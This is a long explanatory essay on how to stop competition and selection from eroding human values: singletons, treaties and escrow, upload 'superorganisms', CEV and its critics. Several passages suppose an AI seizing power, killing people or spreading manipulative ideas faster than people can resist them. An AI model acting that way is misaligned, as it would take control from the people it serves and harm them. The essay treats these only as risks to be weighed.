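Bostrom noted that some eudaemonic agents might survive an open war for resources by binding themselves permanently to the winning side. But a permanent alliance that had no rivals left and could enforce rules on its own members would be a kind of singleton. He would rather form one directly than through a war that wasted lives and resources and might end with a weapon that killed everyone.

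### What a singleton could look like

According to Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?*, a singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent colonies in space within reach. Several singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart to affect each other. His examples of what a singleton could be include:

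- a democratic world government
- a world dictatorship
- a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to challenge
- a stable alliance of the leading powers
- a moral code that almost everyone holds and that provides for its own enforcement.

A singleton could interfere very little in daily life. It could allow new ways of living and step in only if one of them began to threaten its constitution. Bostrom also says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, so the term describes only how power is arranged.

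Because the definition of a singleton is so broad, the claim that only a singleton could control evolution is less dramatic than it sounds. Any arrangement that reliably kept competition in check everywhere would meet most of the definition, even without a president or an army. People disagree about whether humanity could build such an arrangement and whether something looser might be enough.

A singleton that colonised space would have to enforce its laws across distances that a message may take thousands of years to cross. Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the basic laws, one of which would require colonists to give their own descendants the same desire. As technology improved, the checks on each new generation would become stricter, and the probability of defection would fall towards zero. The singleton could also postpone wide colonisation until it had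 mastered the technique.

The checks on colonists have to improve quickly, because a line is almost certain to defect eventually if the chance of defection falls towards zero too slowly. Suppose the chance is 1/2 in the first generation, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The chance that the line is still loyal after *n* generations is then 1/(*n* + 1), which falls to zero. If the chances of defection are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the line has an even chance of staying loyal forever. Since a singleton would send out many lines of colonists, it would also need some way to deal with the few that defected.

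A single world authority would have no control over other civilisations. Assadi credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with the point that the problem returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet. A singleton that had held back its growth for the sake of a good life might then face one that had not. Carlsmith accepts that the restrained singleton would probably lose, but he guesses that life is so rare that no other civilisation is close enough to matter.

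### Three ways to avoid a future nobody chose

Assadi considers Bostrom's solution, a world government, one of three. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. States could also ban them by agreement if they coordinated strongly enough. A strong defensive advantage could let each state ignore its competitors. Any one of these might be enough, though none guarantees success.

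He thinks history can support either side on whether a world government is likely. Bands of foragers gave way to small farming societies, then to empires, and then to a world economy that one or a few superpowers dominate. If this trend continues, it will end in a world state. Yet no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even one that lasted a million years before breaking up would govern for only a tiny part of the time Earth will remain habitable.

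A world government might grow out of international organisations if states gradually gave them the power to use force. It might also come about by conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 to about 15 percent, and a similar surge could take the United States or China from 15 percent to, say, 95. Wealth might still not be enough for conquest. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul make it very dangerous to attack.

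Assadi's example of coordination without a government comes from Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for studying how communities manage shared resources. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, solved the problem that the farmers on Alexander's lake cannot solve. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. No outside authority enforced the rules. A fisher who took someone else's spot harmed only that person, who was there to see it and had good reason to object. On the lake, each polluter does only a little harm to each farmer, so nobody has much reason to confront him.

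This suggests that the design of the rules can matter as much as the goodwill of the people who follow them. But rules might not make a hidden server full of uploads as easy to spot as a boat in the wrong place. States have reached some global agreements, including one to restrict the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but those chemicals were much less valuable than an army of copies would be.

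### What rivals have to know and promise

Rational rivals can fail to agree even when an agreement would benefit them all. Assadi relies on the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why states fight when both would be better off accepting the likely result without a war. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth $100 billion, the stronger one has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them $10 billion. Fighting is worth $50 billion on average to the stronger country and $30 billion to the weaker. Any deal that gives the stronger country territory worth between $50 billion and $70 billion is better for both.

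The deal can fail because the countries have different information. If the stronger country thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, it will want at least $70 billion. If the weaker one thinks its own chance is 60 percent, it will want at least $50 billion. There is not enough to satisfy both. They could compare evidence, but evidence about weapons often helps the enemy. The United States would like rivals to know that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike and hit back, but showing rivals how might help them destroy those forces.

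Technology may help states bargain. Assadi suggests that something like a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that proves a statement without revealing anything else, could let them release only the relevant facts. Reliable lie detectors would let leaders prove how determined they are. But he warns that technology may improve deception instead.

Even with perfect information, the countries may not trust each other's promises. If the stronger one receives 60 percent of the territory, it becomes stronger, and nothing prevents it from demanding more next year, so the weaker country may prefer to fight now. Companies solve this problem with contracts that courts enforce, but no court can force a great power to keep an agreement.

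One remedy is escrow, in which each side deposits money with a third party and forfeits it by breaking the agreement. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed this for environmental treaties. The deposit multiplied by the chance of getting caught must exceed the gain from cheating. If a country could gain $10 billion by cheating and had a 50% chance of getting caught, it would have to deposit more than $20 billion. Escrow might protect a climate treaty, but it would do little to restrain a country that expected to rule the world by cheating, because that country could then take its deposit back.

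Rivals might also build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement automatically. Each side would have to trust a machine that its enemy had helped to design, and a programming contest in 2015 showed how hard that could be. Contestants wrote software that was supposed to check whether an object was a nuclear warhead, and hid a flaw in it that experts reading the code would miss. The winning program could mistake an object with very little nuclear material for a warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling fakes. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid such problems by showing each other their code. Assadi replies that if those systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more from each other's code than we learn from a brain scan.

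Prosperity gives some grounds for hope. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi compares two people who could each attack the other with a 60 percent chance of taking everything and a 40 percent chance of death. If they have $1,000 each, the gamble may tempt them, but if they have a billion dollars each, a second billion is hardly worth the risk of dying. He notes elsewhere that this depends on how much people enjoy extra wealth, which could change. Selection would tend to favor agents that never have enough, because they will acquire more. Uploads living close to subsistence would also be more like the people with $1,000.

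### When the members are copies of each other

Groups of uploads might find all this much easier. Shulman argues in a 2010 paper that selection would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group. A thousand copies of one trusted person have little reason to deceive each other. They start with the same values, and regularly replacing them from the saved original would keep those values from drifting far.

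Selection inside such a group could almost stop. A member that began copying itself for its own benefit would break a rule the others wanted to enforce, and the next replacement would remove it. Selection between groups would continue, favouring those that grew fastest. Uploading could therefore replace competition among billions of individuals with competition among perhaps a few hundred disciplined groups.

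Shulman thought that superorganisms might help to solve global coordination problems, because a few hundred parties can negotiate more easily than billions. He also saw them as a danger to human values, because their discipline would make them formidable rivals. If one group outgrew all the others, it could become a singleton, and the future would then depend on the values of the person originally scanned. That person might be generous, or her copies might have won because employers valued her obedience.

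### What strong defences can and cannot do

If everyone could easily protect their own territory, nobody would need to agree on anything. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where the islanders could go on foraging without fear of farmers until the farmers had suitable ships. Future technology, or the distances between stars, might put everyone in a similar position.

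It is hard to predict whether this will happen. In the Hear This Idea interview, the host suggests that defenders in space could see an attack coming from far away. Assadi answers that a small, very fast projectile can do terrible damage to a planet and can come from any direction. He also imagines that every state owns a bomb that could blow up the world, which would discourage invasion. But if there were 100 states, and each had a 0.1 percent chance per year of setting off its bomb by accident or in anger, the world would have an almost 10 percent chance of ending in any given year.

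Strong defences would also fail to stop two kinds of competition. One is the race for unclaimed territory, which the most obsessive claimants could still win. The other is competition inside each protected territory, where some uploads may copy themselves faster than the rest. Each territory would need its own authority to deal with them, so a defensive advantage would remove the need for a world government only by allowing many smaller governments to do its work.

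### Putting a number on it

Assadi turns his three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If each of the three probabilities is 0.5, the bound is 12.5 percent. For the bound to fall below 1 percent with three equal probabilities, each must be under about 0.215. Someone who dismisses the danger therefore has to be nearly 80 percent sure at each stage that the missing safeguard will appear. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi puts the bound at around one in ten, though he calls the multiplication "kind of goofy". He also thinks the definition should specify that the result is irreversible.

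The bound assumes that humanity or some successor is still in control. If there is a 20 percent chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first, the bound falls from 12.5 percent to 10 percent. The three numbers also depend on each other. Strong defences make it harder to conquer the world, so a future without a world government is more likely than average to have strong defences. Anyone who guesses each factor separately will probably set the last one too high.

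The most doubtful premise is that an evolutionary future is certain if all three safeguards are missing. Patient people might keep their values through the competition and act on them afterwards, as Shulman and Christiano suggest. Competition might also lead, by luck, to something people would have chosen anyway. If these possibilities reduce the chance of an evolutionary future without safeguards from 100 percent to 60 percent, the contribution from worlds without any safeguard falls from 12.5 percent to 7.5 percent.

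But safeguards can also fail. Assadi has some sympathy for the view that a world government would make a mess of the job. If that happened in a fifth of the remaining 87.5 percent of cases, it would add 17.5 percentage points, for a total of 25 percent. On these invented figures, most of the risk comes from worlds where a safeguard exists but fails, and the bound leaves those out. None of this measures the chance of a catastrophe, since a future that nobody chose may still be good.

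### Tyranny without an outside

The most serious objection to a singleton is that it might be a permanent tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that the rulers of a totalitarian world government would have no outside example of a better life. The Soviet Union collapsed partly because its leaders could see that other countries were doing better. A world government could "economically and scientifically stagnate without falling behind". Stagnation might even make the government more secure, because officials find it easier to prevent all change than to work out which changes would threaten them.

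Death is the other traditional limit on tyrants, and technology could remove it. Assadi lists several inventions that might let a civilisation preserve values it had chosen: leaders who do not age, AI systems whose goals never change, and backups that could undo any drift. A dictator could use all of them. Bostrom's scheme for keeping space colonists loyal to a constitution would work just as well if that constitution were cruel.

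Bostrom concedes at the end of his paper that a singleton might increase the risk of a global and permanent oppressive regime. He says that even if only a singleton could prevent the catastrophe, what to promote now is a separate question. His main defence is that a singleton can be small. One that only taxed growth-seekers and enforced property rights would be much less frightening than a world police state. But it would still have to be strong enough to defeat any challenger, and a body that strong could decide to do more.

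The online post *Singleton* argues that people should estimate how likely despotism is before deciding whether to support more global coordination. It counts a singleton as acceptable if it is at least as good as any developed democracy today. This test is useful for people who worry about both despotism and unchecked value evolution, but it does not tell them how to compare the two. A permanent tyranny full of suffering would be worse than a universe of unconscious machines, so even a fairly small chance of such a tyranny might outweigh a larger chance of the machines.

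Even before a singleton existed, trying to create one could be dangerous. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky about AI, Hanson warned against treating a technological contest as a total war in which the winner takes everything, because people who see it that way have little reason to compromise. Yudkowsky was less troubled by a singleton as long as it had good aims. But rivals would need to believe its aims were good, which raises the same problem of information and trust that prevents treaties.

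Assadi prefers to promote agreements between states, partly because they would also reduce the risk of war. Agreements spread power more widely than a world government would. States can also leave them more easily, which helps when an agreement is bad but is a drawback when it is good.

### Would a world government rot?

Hanson has a different fear, that a world government would slowly stop working. As Assadi summarises his view, legal systems, software and firms seem to decay much as organisms age, and younger competitors normally replace them. A world government would have no competitor, so its faults could accumulate for as long as it lasted. Hanson has a similar worry about modern culture's lack of rivals, which a singleton would extend to everything it controlled.

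One reply is that a singleton could keep competition wherever it was useful. Firms could still go bankrupt, and provinces could try different laws and copy the ones that worked. This would do more to protect the economy than to protect the government itself, because a singleton is by definition an authority that nobody can outcompete and replace.

The fears of decay and tyranny partly offset each other. A world government that fell apart after a few centuries would not be a permanent tyranny, but it would not be a permanent solution either, because competition would start again among its successors. The worst case is a government too incompetent to run the world well but strong enough to stop anyone else from trying. Caplan's argument gives some reason to take this seriously, since a regime without rivals could survive incompetence that would destroy an ordinary state.

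### Eating the children

Carlsmith worries that even if the authority worked as planned, it would have to protect good values by stopping rivals with a built-in advantage from being created or from growing strong enough to matter. That could mean limiting reproduction, space settlement or new technology. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children after hearing a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

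The comparison fits a ban better than a tax. Under Bostrom's preferred policy, growth-seeking agents could exist, work and own property, and would lose only their ability to crowd out everyone else. They might still complain, with some justification, that the people in power had rigged the rules to stay there. Some of the successors held back might also be wiser or kinder than the people who wrote the rules, and an authority that judged every newcomer by its founders' standards couldn't discover this.

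Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that the best futures would probably require a good deal of this control, at least over power-maximizers. The world may need similar control for other reasons, such as stopping people from creating minds to torture them or from using a technology that could destroy everything. He is not sure how bad a world of power-maximizers would be, and he doubts that anyone has the foresight to suppress the right competitors and leave the rest alone.

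### Can anyone do much about it?

Assadi measures how tractable a problem is by how far the best reasonable effort would reduce its probability. If value erosion has a 20 percent chance of happening when nobody tries to prevent it and 19 percent when people do, its tractability is only 1 percentage point. He suspects that its tractability is low, because people who fear value erosion usually think that competition shapes history more than decisions do. If they are right, they should doubt that their own decisions will make much difference.

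This is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that nothing can work. Modern states can coordinate across the world to some extent, which the Stone Age people who took up farming could not. It is consistent to believe, as Bostrom does about a singleton, that competition has decided most things so far and that new technology could change this.

Assadi modestly suggests working on better lie detectors and escrow for treaties, and studying whether rivals could ever verify software they had written together. This work would help prevent ordinary wars even if the fear of selection turned out to be mistaken.

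## Who would decide which values to protect?

Treaties or a world government might hold competition back, but somebody would still have to decide which values to protect from it. Making present-day values permanent would also make their mistakes permanent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page on AI, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have locked in a love of glorious death in battle. Leaving values free to change would expose them to selection again, and the ones that spread fastest would win.

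The best-known way out of this dilemma is to act on what people would want, where their wishes agree, if they knew more and had reflected further. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed this standard, known as CEV, as a goal for a superintelligent AI. The same test could guide a human institution, because it depends on why a value changed and not on what kind of mind holds it. A society could accept changes that its members would endorse on reflection, and resist changes that spread only because the people who adopt them multiply.

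### Why not write a list?

Most people who consider what a superintelligence should do come up with a few great moral principles. Yudkowsky complained that they never ask what happens if the principles are wrong. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and a machine that had learned only ten of them, even perfectly, would ignore the rest. It might, for example, keep people safe by taking away their freedom. A list of principles also leaves no room for moral growth. Slavery once seemed normal, and practices we consider harmless may horrify people later. Yudkowsky's candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

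Unguided change is no better, since "not every change is an improvement", as Arbital puts it. It isn't safe to adopt whatever we predict people will believe in a thousand years, because by then they might all have tried to modify their brains and ended up in a permanent stupor of bliss. According to Arbital, changes are more likely to be progress if they come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. Its list does not include values spreading because the people who hold them have more children.

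### What CEV extrapolates

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, roughly what he would choose if he knew better, is to take box B. Giving him box A would not help him.

Fred can also be wrong about himself. Suppose he decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect people. His real motive is hatred, and the reason he gives is a rationalization. But Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, he would be horrified by what he had planned, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

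The process would predict what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". The last condition accounts for how people influence one another, since predicting how each person would develop alone would leave out the social pressures that make people kinder.

Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how far to trust such predictions:

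- **Spread** is unpredictability. Whether someone would come to support a policy might depend on which friend she happened to talk to first.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Someone might want a banana only when he doesn't have one.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree, and at a medium distance she would need a lot of education and argument. At a long distance she would find the wish incomprehensible.

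Coherence is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, without much spread, muddle or strong opposition. It is not a majority vote; Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. He also wanted the process to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a specific outcome. For example, if our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't grasp, that would be a poor reason to fill our lives with it, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

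Two days after he wrote these rules, Yudkowsky decided that they might make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt. He kept them as a guess about the kind of society people might want to live in. CEV was only a starting point, and it could rewrite itself or be replaced by a completely different arrangement if people would want that.

### A society that disagrees about leisure

Suppose 1,000 uploads must decide what to do about leisure. Of these, 600 want to keep it, and 400 have given it up to earn more and make more copies of themselves. Of the 400, 250 stopped resting only because their competitors had, and would gladly rest again if everyone did. Another 50 wrongly believe that breaks make them less productive. The remaining 100 value growth for its own sake and would still prefer constant work after any amount of reflection. On reflection, 50 of the 600 who now want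 leisure would come to agree with these 100.

After reflection, 850 want leisure and 150 do not. CEV can remove disagreement that comes from competitive pressure or a factual mistake, as most of the original disagreement did. The remaining disagreement between the two groups is about what is worth having.

If the 150 only want to work all the time themselves, everyone might agree on a rule that lets them do so but taxes their growth enough to stop them from crowding out the others. Agreement is harder if they want constant work to fill all available space, since they would then strongly oppose the tax. Under Yudkowsky's original rules, a measure to stop leisure from disappearing would still have a better chance than one that gave everyone two days off a week.

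Arbital suggests that an AI should leave people alone where their wishes do not cohere. If they agree that they don't want to be killed but disagree about pizza toppings, it should protect their lives and let them choose their own pizza. This works for pizza because one person's choice of topping doesn't limit anyone else's. But if the authority leaves the uploads alone because reflection didn't settle the disagreement, the 150 will outgrow everyone else and selection will settle it.

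The 150 could fairly object that taxing them settles it too. The best answer is probably that the tax is easier to undo. A later generation could repeal the tax and let the workers grow, but would find it much harder to bring back leisure if nobody who wanted it had survived.

### Alexander's gardener

Alexander ends "Meditations on Moloch" by calling for something powerful enough to end the competition. He sees some appeal in monarchy, because a king who has already won every contest doesn't need to sacrifice anything to win another. But a king may be a Caligula or a Stalin, and a well-run kingdom would still have to compete with its neighbours. So he wants to put a "Gardener" in charge of the universe to optimise it for human values. He thinks the first machine able to design smarter machines might get so far ahead that it could suppress all its rivals permanently. The essay portrays the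 competition as Moloch, a god only another god can kill, and Alexander's candidate is Elua, a god of flowers, art and free love.

The comparison with monarchy is weak because real kings need generals and officials and must keep competing for their loyalty. A machine that did not need supporters could avoid that competition, but nobody could restrain it by withdrawing support.

Alexander mentions art, science, love, philosophy and consciousness, but doesn't explain how the gardener would find out what human values are. His list might be enough for a modest gardener whose only job was to keep those things from vanishing. A gardener that optimised the whole universe would need something much more like CEV, because anything missing from the list could disappear as completely as if Moloch had won. Even the modest gardener would need some way to revise its list, or it would always protect only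 what one essayist valued in 2014.

### Would reflection bring people together?

Yudkowsky expects some agreement for two reasons. First, he thinks many quarrels rest on factual mistakes or on impulses that people would rather not have. Second, he thinks hatreds tend to cancel each other out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, wanted compatible things.

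But he accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent, and said that the process should then fail visibly instead of producing a made-up answer. He would let the programmers try perhaps three reasonable definitions of what humanity wants, but not sixteen, because by then they would be choosing a definition for the result it gave. Arbital treats a complete failure to cohere as a sign that the definition is bad, since most people would surely still want not to be turned into paperclips.

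People who agree about paperclips may still disagree about the outcomes Bostrom fears. Some people care only about reducing suffering. If they kept that view on reflection, they might prefer an economy of unconscious machines to one full of people who sometimes suffer. Others care mainly about spreading life as widely as possible, and might accept a future of joyless drudgery if it contained enough living things. Both groups are probably small, and a large majority might still oppose both outcomes, but nobody has yet established empirically whether people would unite against the worst results of selection.

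### When the method decides the answer

A deeper objection is that reflection has no single result, because there are many ways to reflect. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) examines the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. This had been roughly Carlsmith's best guess about ethics, but he found problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity in it.

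Choosing which idealised version of ourselves to trust is circular. We might let a wiser self decide, but we need to know what wisdom is before we can find that self. Yudkowsky anticipated this problem and argued that we can start with simpler changes, such as knowing more and thinking faster, and ask the resulting person what wisdom is. We then extrapolate towards that kind of wisdom and ask again. He admitted that different starting points might lead to different final answers, each of which would look best by its own standards, but this did not greatly trouble him as long as the result was a good place to live.

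Indeterminacy about what someone would endorse matters more for value drift. Suppose an upload wants to know whether she would endorse giving up leisure. If she first spends a year discussing it with friends, she concludes that she would lose too much. If she first spends a year with her motivation edited so that she loves work, she concludes that leisure was a waste of time. Both versions know the same facts, and each is satisfied with how she reached her view. An employer who wanted tireless workers could choose the second procedure and truthfully report that the workers endorsed giving up leisure.

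We could require people to endorse each step before they take it. This would rule out the edit if she objected to it in advance. It wouldn't settle which steps to offer her first, and a long series of small steps could take her somewhere she would never have agreed to go directly. This may resemble the gradual drift that alarmed Nesov, except that she would have a reason she accepted for every step, whereas selection can replace her without her being given one.

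The third problem, passivity, comes from treating our values as something to discover instead of something to decide. Carlsmith concludes that we can't forever try to approximate the people we would become in ideal conditions, and often have to create ourselves here and now. He imagines choosing between the favourite world of a far more advanced version of himself and a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He thinks the puppies are a fairly safe choice, because he can see their appeal for himself.

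*On the limits of idealized values* argues that, without strong empirical assumptions, idealisation cannot provide a privileged and authoritative standard of value. This is a serious problem for the theory that Arbital pairs with CEV, which identifies what is right with what an idealised self would want, but it is less serious for CEV as a policy. An authority that wanted to restrain selection could admit that several procedures were reasonable and use one of them, provided that the result was better than letting the fastest copiers decide. Yudkowsky himself wrote that CEV would have no moral authority, and that he would not feel obliged to change his mind if its result conflicted with his views.

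### Should the present have a veto?

If the procedure is uncertain, it seems wise to check its answer before acting on it, but this brings back the danger of freezing today's values. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might be horrified by interracial marriage, and Yudkowsky thinks that even most abolitionists would have been disgusted. He expects something about the future to horrify us no matter how good it is. If people today could veto the answer, they could therefore block the moral growth that CEV is supposed to allow.

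Without any check, a mistake in the procedure might destroy everyone. Arbital describes Greeks who virtuously refuse to look at their machine's plans. Because they built the machine badly, it turns their world into paperclips.

Yudkowsky's compromise is a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. The judge can stop a disaster but can't edit the future to suit his own tastes. This limits the temptation to interfere, but it leaves an enormous decision to one person, who would have to tell a moral advance that looks horrible from a real horror. Yudkowsky said that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all ten right.

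### Reflection as a contest for status

People argue about morality to find out what is right, but also to impress their friends, prove their loyalty and defeat their rivals. If moral opinions spread because they bring status, then competition shapes the discussion that is supposed to correct it, and more discussion may make people more extreme without making them wiser.

Selection can happen inside a debating society. Suppose eleven members rate their own radicalism from 0 to 10, one at each score, and anyone more than 3 points below the average finds the others unbearable and leaves. The average starts at 5, so the members at 0 and 1 leave. This raises the average to 6, so the member at 2 leaves. The average is then 6.5, so the member at 3 leaves. The average settles at 7, although nobody has changed their mind. The remaining members might sincerely believe that their discussions have moved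 the group forward.

An idealised person who reflected outside society, with nobody to impress, might still be influenced by status. She would start with her present desires, which include the desire for status, and she might imagine an audience. She would also lose the benefits of arguing with other people, which is why CEV includes growing up together. Yudkowsky allows the process to ignore social influences that people would not want it to include, such as whatever makes trashy television so appealing. This helps if people would disown their status-seeking once they saw it clearly, but some might not, especially those whose moral reputation had made them powerful.

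### Whose wishes count?

CEV starts from the wishes of all humans now alive. Arbital defends this as a simple boundary that many people could accept before knowing the result. The boundary leaves out animals and the dead, but the process could add them later if most living people would, on reflection, want to include them. A small group that cared strongly about animals might also be enough to protect them, since few people would care strongly about hurting them.

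A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that this boundary was as obvious as it looked. A rich person might want to weight people by their present influence, a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived, and a woman with many children might count the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter also thought equal votes were an odd way to avoid conflict, because they would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the project needed.

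Uploads make it much harder to decide who gets a say. If every mind had an equal vote, one person whose copies doubled daily could outnumber 8 billion others in 33 days, given enough computers. A proposal from the *Superintelligence 18* discussion would prevent this by giving each family of copies one vote. The date of the count also matters, because CEV can separate the effects of reflection from those of selection only if it starts with a population that selection has not already changed. If an authority waited until selection had removed nearly everyone who cared about leisure, CEV would extrapolate the wishes of those who were left.

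Even an early count of people's values might go badly. Yudkowsky worried about the real possibility that 80 percent of humanity would turn out to be selfish and would let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, since this would not disadvantage the people voting. He would rather switch the machine off than rule this out in advance with a bill of rights, because writing one would mean the programmers were imposing their own morality on everyone.

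Arbital describes a later safeguard in which the project's contributors would get a yes-or-no vote, based on their extrapolated wishes, on the result for all humanity. If they rejected it, the process would run again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they held unchecked power. If the contributors rejected the second result too, the machine would shut down. This would protect the tortured minds if the contributors were kinder than everyone else, but contributors have a self-serving reason to believe that they are.

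Giving minorities more influence can also be dangerous. In a 2023 note on the page, Yudkowsky credited Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in one method of negotiation, in which a random person becomes dictator if the talks fail. Suppose 99 percent of people would create a heaven worth 1 point to everybody, while 1 percent would create a hell worth −100 points to everyone else. If talks fail, an ordinary person's expected score is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. This is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the 1 percent could demand the whole future in exchange for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the method, and added that CEV "probably wasn't a good move" anyway for humans at their present level of intelligence, even with a long time to deliberate.

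Arbital also advises against CEV as a goal for a first advanced AI, because it is so complicated. That first AI should do a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and people might agree to attempt CEV afterwards.

### Waiting before deciding

If nobody yet knows which values to protect, we might try to protect the ability to decide later. Yudkowsky hoped that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". It would provide emergency first aid until people were wise enough that their decisions matched their volitions, and then ordinary votes would take over.

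The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill are associated with a slower proposal, the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself reasonably safe, then take as long as it needed to work out what a good future would be, and only then take irreversible steps. A less ambitious aim would be to keep many good futures possible without first agreeing which is best. Both approaches rely on real people to do the reflecting, so nobody has to predict what an idealised person would think.

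Real people take time to reflect, and selection continues while they do. If the leisured uploads in the earlier example debated the value of leisure for a year while their rivals doubled monthly, they would fall from 99 percent of the population to about 2 percent, even if none of them changed their minds. A machine that could calculate coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) within hours would avoid this problem.

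By the same mathematics, a type that starts with 99 percent of the population keeps its majority for *T* years only if the other type's annual growth rate exceeds its own by less than about 4.6/*T*. That allows a gap of up to 4.6 percentage points for a century of reflection, but less than half a point for a thousand years. A long reflection among uploads would therefore require strict control over who multiplies, and an authority that can enforce it.

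This authority would have an easier task than one that had to choose the final values. It could limit each family of copies to one vote, so that people could gain support by persuading others with good arguments but not by making a thousand copies of themselves. Growth-seekers could take part in the debate and might even win it.

The arrangement has weaknesses. The fastest-growing members of a family could take control of its vote, so a similar rule would have to apply inside families. Fixed votes would be little use if one side became rich enough to ignore them or bought the best propaganda. And the people in charge of the delay would have to give up power when it ended, even though they could always claim that humanity needed more time.

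A delay might still freeze some values. Yudkowsky guessed that whatever replaced CEV would have a built-in bill of rights to rule out the worst outcomes. He thought those rights might bind every later system forever, even if people changed their minds.

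## Does accepting the human case strengthen or weaken the worry about AI?

Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligent AI to protect human values, but he also thinks such an AI is the thing most likely to destroy them. Someone who accepts that unchecked human value evolution could be a catastrophe has to decide whether AI is another case of the same danger, a much faster and more extreme case, or a way to end it. These answers overlap, but they depend on different facts.

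### One more case

Hanson comes closest to the view that AI is not a special case, since he expects our human descendants to have very different values from ours too. If he is right, someone who already fears human value evolution has little extra reason to fear AI.

Suppose AI has a 30 percent chance of ruining the future, whatever happens to human values. If human value evolution alone had a 10 percent chance of ruining it, AI would raise the total risk to 37 percent. If human value evolution had a 90 percent chance, AI would raise the total only to 93 percent. Pessimism about human values therefore makes AI matter less, because the future is more likely to be ruined even without AI.

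Accepting the human case would weaken the worry about AI only if three conditions held. The human danger would have to be very likely, and Bostrom claims only that it is a serious possibility. AI's values would have to be no further from ours than our descendants' values will be. The timing would also have to make no difference, which is hard to believe. Without mind uploading, selection among humans takes centuries, during which people could look for a remedy. An AI that seized power in the next few decades would remove that chance and might kill people who are alive today.

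### The same danger, but faster

If AI changes values much faster than people do, accepting the human case strengthens the worry about AI. Nesov argued that speed doesn't affect how bad the final result is, but it does affect whether anyone can prevent it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out that societies slowly develop "antibodies" against harmful ideas, as many people have learned to distrust spam. AI could create and test new ideas so quickly that the harmful ones spread before people learn to resist them. It could also find ideas that exploit human weaknesses more effectively, as recommendation algorithms already do.

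This answer requires AI to be faster than the alternatives. It would clearly be faster than ordinary human inheritance, but uploads could also copy themselves in days, so the comparison depends on which technology arrives first.

The other requirement is that AI's values differ from ours more than our descendants' would. Humans have similar bodies, genes and brains, which AI systems lack. But many AI systems learn from human writing, which might bring their values closer to ours. If AI were fast but fairly humanlike, it would resemble uploads more than an alien invasion, and the arguments about uploads would apply to it directly.

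### AI as the remedy

Alexander's gardener and Yudkowsky's CEV would both use AI to end the competition. This could work only if the AI was strong enough to restrain every rival and did what its makers intended, and if they intended something good. A more modest version would use AI to verify treaties, which requires less power, but people would still have to negotiate the treaties.

Even for someone who believes in this remedy, the human case gives only weak support for building powerful AI as soon as possible. Suppose human value evolution has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, spread evenly over the next thousand years. A 20-year delay then adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, so the delay is worthwhile if it makes AI even 1 percentage point less likely to go wrong. The case for hurrying would be stronger if uploads were about to arrive, or if Hanson is right that a shrinking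 population will eventually stop innovating.

### Would our ancestors have called us a catastrophe?

All this assumes that a change in values can be a catastrophe, but earlier generations would have said the same about us. Kulveit and colleagues note that many past cultures would have found the modern Western emphasis on individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. A devout villager in 1300 might conclude that modern Europeans, many of whom never pray, had lost the only thing that mattered. We must either accept by her judgment that we are already living in a catastrophe, or explain why our judgment of people in 2700 should count when hers of us does not.

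The usual reply is to ask how values changed and, as Carlsmith does for the ancient Greeks, whether the people who held the earlier values would approve of the change on reflection. The abolition of slavery is a good test case because nearly everyone now regards it as progress.

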